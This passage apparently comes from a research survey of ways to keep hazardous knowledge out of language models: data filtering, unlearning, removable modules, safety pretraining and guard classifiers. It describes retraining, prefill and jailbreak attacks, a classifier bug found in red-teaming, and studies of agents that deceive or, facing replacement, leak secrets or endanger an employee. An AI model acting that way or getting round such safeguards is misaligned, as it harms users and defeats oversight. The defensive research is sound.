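The effect was hard to measure because a model can beat chance on the standard test without having the knowledge. The test has four options per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They saw no loss in the filtered models on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

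The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's weights. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge. Retraining on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. Since those articles taught no dangerous biology, the models with circuit breaking must still have contained it.

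O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. Someone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred training steps could easily run thousands. The researchers expect an attacker to have more trouble getting good data, because the public test and its document collection cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

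They also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores.

Anthropic's own experiment, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), had a more modest result. It covered a wider domain that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. The most accurate was a large language model that followed written rules, but running it on the whole collection would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model trained for the task, which was nearly as accurate.

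Anthropic's filter reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and the researchers left retraining for future work. In Kletz's terms, Anthropic's filter reduced the inventory, and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* came closer to eliminating it.

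One of Anthropic's filters, in which the larger model double-checked the smaller one's decisions, failed. A model pretrained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one pretrained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ from the artificial documents on which they had tested the classifiers. A classifier's test score is therefore weak evidence that filtering with it will keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge.

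### Filtering single words, and the effect of size

Dropping whole documents wastes useful text, because an article about farming may be removed for a single mention of salmonella. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their most effective version replaced each unwanted token with a blank marker. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous domain, and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of the rest of biology.

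An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model did. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none in other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. The paper suggests this is because a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one also learns the details of each subject. Filtering out a subject removes the text a model would need to learn its details.

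All of these models are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as unsettled whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

The effect of filtering is also unclear for models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, improved at some potentially dangerous tasks when researchers retrained it on the virus genomes its developers had left out. Nobody knows how well it would have done if the developers had included those genomes from the start, so this result does not show how much the filtering achieved.

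Some researchers have worried that removing knowledge from a model would make it harder to control, since a model might need to understand a subject to refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions about as often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It would have more trouble refusing questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

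### Unlearning and how to test it

Filtering is no help with a model that already exists, and pretraining a replacement is expensive. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. (Some methods leave the weights alone and interfere with the model as it runs, but *K-Bench* (2026) points out that these may hide the knowledge without removing it.)

One common method reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce text about the unwanted subject. Ordinary training on other text protects the model's general ability. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations towards a random direction whenever the subject comes up. A developer can also train the model on wrong answers about the subject.

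A low score afterwards could mean that the information has gone or that the model has stopped producing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information has gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

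where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that year, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They apply unlearning to a set of facts that are unrelated to one another, then retrain the model on some of them. If the model's answers about the other facts improve, the information must still have been in the weights, because the retraining did not supply it.

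One study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining on facts learned in pretraining, so most of that knowledge was still in the models after unlearning.

The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers to 53 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent (53/60). But guessing alone would score 25 percent, so only 28 of the 35 points above chance have returned, which is 80 percent.

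In one test, retraining recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge even after stronger unlearning had reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to 25 percent. The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model after pretraining, for which two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. An unlearning method may therefore look more effective than it is if a developer tests it only on newly taught facts.

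The test can show that knowledge remains but cannot prove its removal, because each fact might be hidden in a different part of the model. It also requires independent facts. Deeb and Roger point out that this rules out testing a skill such as programming, which does not divide into unrelated parts.

Later work still mostly finds that models can relearn what unlearning was meant to remove. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that two unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities too.

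### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment that helps explain why unlearning fails. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. To make the bilingual model unlearn Korean, they trained it to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

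They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's hidden Korean had therefore been stored in its old weights, and training on outputs had not removed it.

A model that lacks a capability can behave almost identically in ordinary tests to one that has merely stopped showing it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a hazard is absent.

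The experiment also suggests that distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an old one, can make unlearning harder to reverse. Developers already use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model and then distilled it into an untrained one. The new models resisted relearning far better than models with unlearning alone, and in some cases nearly as well as models trained on filtered data.

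The result depends on how well the unlearning worked. In a test of removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, the weakest of three methods left the model with 62 percent accuracy on the skills it should have kept. That model's distilled copy was also less resistant to relearning than copies made with the other methods.

Starting from a blank model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ stands for the weights after unlearning and N for random noise, the damaged weights are

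(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α at 1 nothing of the old model survives. The damaged model then learns to imitate the one it came from. At its strongest setting the method was as robust as filtering and retraining, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

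These were mostly small models, and the skills were easy to tell apart. The method also made unlearning more robust on a test of weapons-related knowledge, but hazardous biology overlaps with useful biology much more than Korean does with English.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filters make many mistakes at the scale of a pretraining collection, and the model can learn whatever they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that one filter from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of the documents it targeted, but only 44 percent of what it removed was on the subject.

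*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed controlling where a model stores what it learns. For each batch of training text, a computer calculates small corrections to all the model's weights, known together as the gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network.

Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small share of each layer for the dangerous subject and treat the training text according to its label:

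- Text labelled dangerous can change only the reserved weights.
- When the model processes text labelled safe, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method also works on unlabelled dangerous text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model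 would have been trained on all of it, with no reserved weights to delete afterwards.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much biology text it took to bring each version back to the level of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
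| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it made training on general knowledge 5 to 6 percent less efficient. The model's slightly weaker general ability may explain part of its resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, masking did no better than the lighter filter in the later stages of retraining.

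Filtering sometimes has a smaller advantage over unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens of retraining as undoing RMU, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many. One likely reason for the smaller advantage is that Wikipedia articles are easy to sort by subject, while medical remarks are scattered across web documents about other things. How well filtering resists retraining seems to depend heavily on how much the filter misses.

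Roland and colleagues used removable parts at a larger scale. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. In one experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each version.

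In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM closely matched filtering. It did better when half of the training data had no labels. The unfiltered model needed only 60 percent of its training to predict text on the removed subjects as well as the GRAM model did, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model. (Lower is better here, and even a model with none of the subject matter scores well above zero, because it can still predict ordinary language.)

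GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would partly restore the removed knowledge. They also do not know whether later safety training would strengthen or erode the separation between modules. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any production model.

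*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to make hazardous knowledge removable without pretraining a new model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The method adds new experts to an existing model, trains the hazardous knowledge into them, and trains the original experts to work without it. The developer can then delete the new experts.

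A removable module can eliminate a hazard or only guard against it, depending on what the developer does with it. If a company deletes the virology module and publishes the rest of the model, people who download the model do not receive the knowledge it contained. If the company keeps the module on its servers and switches it on for approved customers, the hazard remains, and safety depends on the system that checks who is asking, which is an interlock and can fail as other interlocks do.

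### Looking it up or working it out

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave their models the relevant abstract along with each question, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and the supplied text. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself.

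O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less convincing for a long project, where a model's general knowledge of biology could help someone combine many papers or work out why an experiment failed.

A capable model might also reconstruct what the filter removed. The earlier calculation about a 500-word recipe assumed that an ignorant model would have to guess each word, which made success practically impossible. A model that can derive some of the steps from general chemistry would have far better odds. *Open Technical Problems* asks whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the harmless data left by a filter, and cites several studies in which language models inferred general facts from scattered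 evidence.

Rathi and Radford reply that such a model would have to reason about the subject at length before it could help, which would give a classifier much more to detect than a short question and an immediate answer. This is a good argument for combining filtering with guards, but it holds only when the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning. The filtering experiments provide little evidence on this question because they used small models and mostly measured knowledge, not the ability to solve new problems.

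### Separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge

Filtering works best when the dangerous material is specific and rare, such as precise facts about a virus, which come from a small number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why it does little against toxic language, which a model can produce without specialized facts.

Programming is a harder case than virology. Code is common in training data, developers want their models to be good at it, and people can use the same skill to find flaws whether they intend to fix or exploit them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when harmful and useful abilities overlap this much, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

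In the cybersecurity experiment, the removable module learned from security research papers, while the main network learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Without the module, the model predicted security papers badly, but this does not show that it had become worse at breaking into computers.

Even in biology, dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Anthropic found that an overly aggressive weapons filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. Making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a weapon, so removing what would help an attacker may also leave the model unable to help people preparing a defence.

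One answer, suggested by Rathi and Radford, is to offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer would not have to pretrain twice, because it could train the missing material back in fairly cheaply, though an attacker would still find this expensive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. This would work because a filtered model can still use information in documents it is given, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

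Both proposals keep the hazard but confine it to fewer places, much as a chemical company might run a dangerous process at one well-protected site. The AI company then has to decide whom to trust with access, protect the full model or the database from theft, and accept that some legitimate researchers will not get access.

### Models that anyone can download

Removing knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose weights are public. Anyone can run such a model without classifiers or train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. To restore the removed knowledge, a user has to collect the data and train the model on it again. Removal therefore works without the user's cooperation, but it offers less protection when retraining is easy or when the model can look up or work out what was removed.

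Removing dangerous knowledge helps less when a model stays on its developer's servers, because safeguards already stop many attacks. It is still useful, since an attacker who gets past the safeguards would have less to extract.

When OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* notes that several companies have mentioned such filtering without saying precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune that companies avoid discussing their pretraining partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks. As a result, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has removed all of a hazard or only part of it.

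## Teaching safety from the start, or building a different kind of model

Data filtering can keep specific facts out of a model, but it does little to change how the model tends to behave. Wei and colleagues suggested that resolving the conflict between a model's objectives might require developers to teach it human values during pretraining, along with language. Several groups have since tried this. A more radical option is substitution in Kletz's sense, which here means using a less hazardous kind of system for the same job.

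### Marking good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues kept undesirable text in the training data but labelled it. A program rated each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the rating. The model learned to predict this marked text, so when the researchers later began a passage with the "good" marker, the model continued with the kind of text that had followed that marker in training.

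Bayes' rule gives the ideal result. If p(y) is the probability of a text y in ordinary pretraining, then

p(y | good) = p(y) × p(good | y) / p(good)

where p(good | y) is the chance that the scorer marks y as good. If the scorer always marks a text as bad, an ideal model never writes it after a "good" marker. The usual safety training cannot reduce a probability to zero in this way. The method also has only one objective, predicting the text, so safety does not have to compete with a penalty for leaving the pretrained model behind.

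The result then depends on how accurate the scorer is. Suppose 2 percent of sentences are toxic, and the scorer misses one toxic sentence in 20 and wrongly rejects 1 percent of harmless ones. About 0.1 percent of what an ideal model writes after a "good" marker will still be toxic.

The experiments used very small models, with 124 million parameters, and had three goals: avoiding offensive text, protecting personal information and writing tidy computer code. The markers cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Models with markers matched ordinary ones on language tests but were worse at writing working code. Starting early helped, as the score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway through.

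Korbak and colleagues then had another language model write prompts to provoke bad text and improve them over ten rounds. The models with markers resisted better than ordinary ones, but their scores kept getting worse without levelling off. These models had also learned the bad text, so anyone who could insert the "bad" marker could ask for it. The marker is therefore only a guard on a dangerous capability, which remains in the model.

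### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used this idea in a larger model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and rewrote those scoring 1 to 3 to add context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages so that a search procedure could avoid wording likely to lead to the tag.

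After the same safety training, SafeLM and a model pretrained on raw web text both refused nearly all direct harmful requests. They began to differ after further training on school mathematics, which is harmless but can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
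| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues found that training a model on only the safest pages made it less safe, and they think this was because it had never learned how to respond to harmful material. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that a model trained without medical text easily learned to refuse medical questions. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford removed a single subject, which a model can recognise as unfamiliar, whereas harmful pages cover many subjects.

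Maini and colleagues reported no loss of general ability, but a later comparison was less favourable. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SafeLM and an ordinary model of the same design the same safety training. Mathematics training then raised SafeLM's rate of harmful answers from 0.16 to 0.80 percent, and the ordinary model's from 2.58 to 14.16 percent. However, SafeLM averaged 27 percent on four tests of ability, against 48 percent for the ordinary model. On a broad knowledge test with four options per question, it scored 26.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Part of the gap in ability could come from differences in the amount of pretraining rather than from the safety data.

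Harmful training had a much larger effect on SafeLM. When Shang and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the mathematics examples with harmful questions and answers, the model gave harmful answers to 41 percent of test requests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, pushed the rate above 75 percent by training SafeLM on harmful examples. They also found that the model was easy to attack by supplying the first words of a harmful answer. SafeLM evidently kept much of its capability to do harm, so its training method moderates the hazard but does not eliminate it. One would expect this, because the method rewrites dangerous pages to preserve their information.

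Li and colleagues used a small artificial world of drugs and effects to show how a model can learn harmful answers from harmless text. A harmful request asks which drug causes an effect such as heart failure. They removed every training sentence that led from a harmful effect to its cause, but kept sentences that led from a drug to its effects, since patients need to know about side effects. The model could still infer the cause from the effect. It answered 31 percent of harmful requests when an attacker supplied the start of the reply, and 43 percent after retraining on harmless data. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly solved the problem, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. Real filters face the same tradeoff whenever a safety warning contains a fact that could also be used to cause harm.

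Their own method inserts a verdict, safe or unsafe, after every hundred words or so of pretraining text and teaches the model to stop after an unsafe one. After harmful training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 7 percent of requests when its developer controlled both the training and the conversation format. Without those controls, the rate was 79.5 percent. The model has to recognise the danger and then stop its reply, so this method is also a guard, although the model learns it during pretraining.

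Some of SafeLM's resilience can transfer to other models. Shang and colleagues used SafeLM's predictions to correct an ordinary model's replies word by word as it wrote them. The ordinary model kept its ability, and mathematics training raised its rate of harmful answers to 5 percent, compared with 14 percent without the correction. The advantage disappeared once a fifth of the later training examples were harmful.

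### A stage between pretraining and safety training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that models were often most robust when safety measures began 20 to 60 percent of the way through pretraining, rather than at the start. Starting at the beginning worked better with search procedures that steer the model away from harmful text.

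*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate training stage after pretraining. For each request, the pretrained model writes a short document describing what the user wants, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then writes out its reasoning and an answer, guided by a reference answer. A second model rejects poor examples, and the first model trains on the rest. Mathematics problems and attempts to steal passwords go through the same steps, so the model practises safety as part of ordinary reasoning. The best mixture had one harmful request for every three harmless ones. When trained only on harmful requests, the model never gave a harmful answer but also refused many harmless questions.

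The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family after the models were trained further on general examples with no safety material.

| Earlier training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining only | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Extra training on data from Maini and colleagues | 37.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| Safety mid-training | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

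Safety mid-training did not visibly reduce ability. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 75 percent on general tests, compared with 59 percent after ordinary pretraining alone. In a separate test, leaving safety tasks out of later reinforcement learning lowered the mid-trained model's final safety score by 1.4 points, compared with 13.2 points for the ordinary model.

Zhao and colleagues measured safety with fixed sets of prompts, including known jailbreaks, and all the later training was harmless. SafeLM also did well under harmless training, but harmful training then revealed harmful capabilities it still had. Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that ordinary further training need not undo a model's safety, but they don't show how well the method would withstand an attacker who adapts.

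### Text about AI

Pretraining text about AI may also affect a model's harmful tendencies. The web has many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the material about AI. For some models, they added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant.

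| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, and much of the benefit lasted through ordinary safety training. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Average ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked nearly as well, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of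 bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

Choosing between two written options is much simpler than working as an agent. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on the same documents, then trained it in reasoning. The good documents still helped on the two-option questions, though less. When the model acted as an agent, average results were about the same with good documents, bad documents or no extra documents. In conversations, good and bad documents had similar effects, and both often helped. OpenAI suggests that making the subject more prominent may have mattered more than the example set by the AI in the documents. The experiment left out safety training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

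Documents that explain a developer's rules have worked better with agents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on texts that discuss a set of written principles and the reasons for them, then on conversations that follow the principles. They tested each model as a company's email assistant that discovers it may be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The rate of these harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48 and 14 percent, though with many more conversations it matched the combined training in the second model. Training on the documents as well reduces a harmful tendency at its source, but the evidence comes from one family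 of scenarios.

### JT-Safe-V2

A research team at China Mobile uses the engineers' phrase for a complete model. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *JT-Safe-V2*, describe a 35-billion-parameter model as "safety-by-design" because safety affects every stage of its development. They made four main changes:

- Labels on the training text record such things as its source, date, credibility, reasoning and purpose.
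- Pretraining keeps the size of its adjustments constant and then averages saved copies of the model, which makes training more stable.
- Reinforcement learning rewards accurate, safe, well-formatted and helpful answers.
- A separate router sends each task to one of several models or agents.

The finished model scores well on safety tests. It beat Qwen3.5-35B, a model of the same size, on two of four tests of resistance to attack and trailed it on the other two. In one experiment that isolated the effect of the labels, they raised a truthfulness score from 81.5 to 86.5 percent. But the experiments of this kind measured knowledge and truthfulness, not harmful answers, so the good safety scores could come mostly from the reinforcement learning, which resembles the safety training of other models.

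Better labels may reduce one hazard, the tendency to state falsehoods, at its source. This fits Varshney and Alemzadeh's version of inherent safety, in which the hazard is a bad prediction. But none of the four changes is meant to remove dangerous knowledge or limit what an agent can do. The router can also send work to models that have not had JT-Safe-V2's training, giving priority to DeepSeek-V3.2 for difficult reasoning and GLM-5 for long programs. On dangerous capabilities, JT-Safe-V2 moves safety work earlier but does not meet the engineers' standard.

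### A predictor without goals

Substitution would replace the general-purpose agent with a different kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events but pursue no goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world, another would use them to answer questions, and both would account for their own uncertainty. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

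The argument for building a different kind of model starts from how companies now train AI agents. In experiments, some agents have deceived people or tried to preserve themselves, although nobody gave them those goals. A system without goals would have no reason to do either. It could still be very useful. For example, a scientist who wants to know why a drug failed needs a good explanation more than an assistant that acts alone.

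An ordinary pretrained model is also a predictor, but it predicts what people would write, and people have goals. If it receives half a story about a blackmailer, it may well continue the blackmail. Scientist AI would instead estimate which explanation of the evidence is most likely true. Experiments have yet to settle whether a very capable system trained this way would stay free of goals.

A different kind of model could still hold dangerous knowledge. A system that understands chemistry well enough to explain why a drug failed may also be able to explain how a nerve agent works, so its developer would need to filter its training data or add safeguards.

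Users could also turn the predictor into an agent with a short program:

1. The program asks which available action is most likely to achieve the user's goal.
2. It carries out that action.
3. It adds the result to its next question and starts again.

The program pursues a goal even though the predictor does not. A defender of the proposal can reply that the goal comes from a person and that the predictor adds no hidden aim. This would remove the hazard of scheming, but misuse and the damage from a badly chosen goal would remain.

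Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It could predict whether an agent's next action would cause harm, and the surrounding system could block the action if the risk was too high. In that role it would be a guard, because the agent would still be hazardous. It would also have to be independent of the agent, since two systems that learned from the same text might share blind spots.

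### Models built for one job

A model built for a single task can be a more modest substitute. A chess program cannot explain how to make a poison, however someone words the request, because it does not process language. Its developer can also check fairly easily what it can produce, since every output is a chess move.

However, a narrow purpose does not make a model harmless. A model trained only on virus genomes could be more dangerous than most chatbots. Many products with a narrow purpose also run on a general model. The chatbot that recommends walking trails, for example, uses a general language model, so telling it to discuss only trails adds a guard but leaves its other capabilities in place. Substitution would require a model that had never learned much else, and such a model might understand its users' questions less well.

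General models are also strong competitors. Feng and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model with Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. The specialist cost about a ninth as much to run but scored 37.5 percent on a set of competition problems, against 85.7 percent for the general model. A programming specialist scored 26.3 percent on a coding test, against 65.9 percent. Size probably explains much of the difference, but a customer choosing between the products would care mainly about how well they perform.

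Narrow models can still do some of the work. A router that chose among large and small models slightly outscored Qwen3-235B on average and cost 31 percent less. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to use small specialized models for easy tasks, though the general model remains in the system for hard ones. Few companies installed the compact distillation device that Kletz described, even though it was cheaper. A safer AI system that performs worse will be harder to sell unless customers or regulators take the lower hazard into account.

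## Guards around the model and the Fable 5 dispute

A company that sells a general-purpose model with its dangerous capabilities intact depends on guards such as trained refusal and classifiers. An input classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and an output classifier does the same for each answer. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer has chosen.

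No threshold perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, so the developer has to trade missed dangerous requests against false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day, and 100 of them are dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 100,000 |

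With the lower threshold, the classifier catches nine more dangerous requests and blocks 95,000 more harmless ones, or over 10,000 for each extra catch. Even with the higher threshold, about 98 percent of the blocked requests are harmless, because dangerous requests are rare.

A developer who deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless has added a safety margin, the nearest thing a language model has to a bridge's safety factor. Unlike a bridge's extra steel, which the owner pays for, a classifier's margin burdens users such as chemistry students and security engineers when the system turns down their questions.

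### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic trained a pair of these guards.

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Explaining school chemistry is on the harmless list, and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is on the harmful one.
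2. A model with no training in refusal writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples, disguise some of them with known jailbreaks and invent new attacks.
4. The developers train two language models to sort the results, and add ordinary harmless text to keep false alarms down.

After every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system can therefore show users an answer as the model writes it and still cut off a harmful one.

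Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype (red-teaming). It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers' central estimate is that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on this.

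None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, because a software fault in the connection between the output classifier and the rest of the system let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

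The prototype refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it far too strict to sell, so the human testing is weak evidence about any guard that customers would tolerate. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, of kinds left out of its training, from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The popular summary of this work, thousands of hours of attack and a refusal rate below half a percent, combines results from two different systems.

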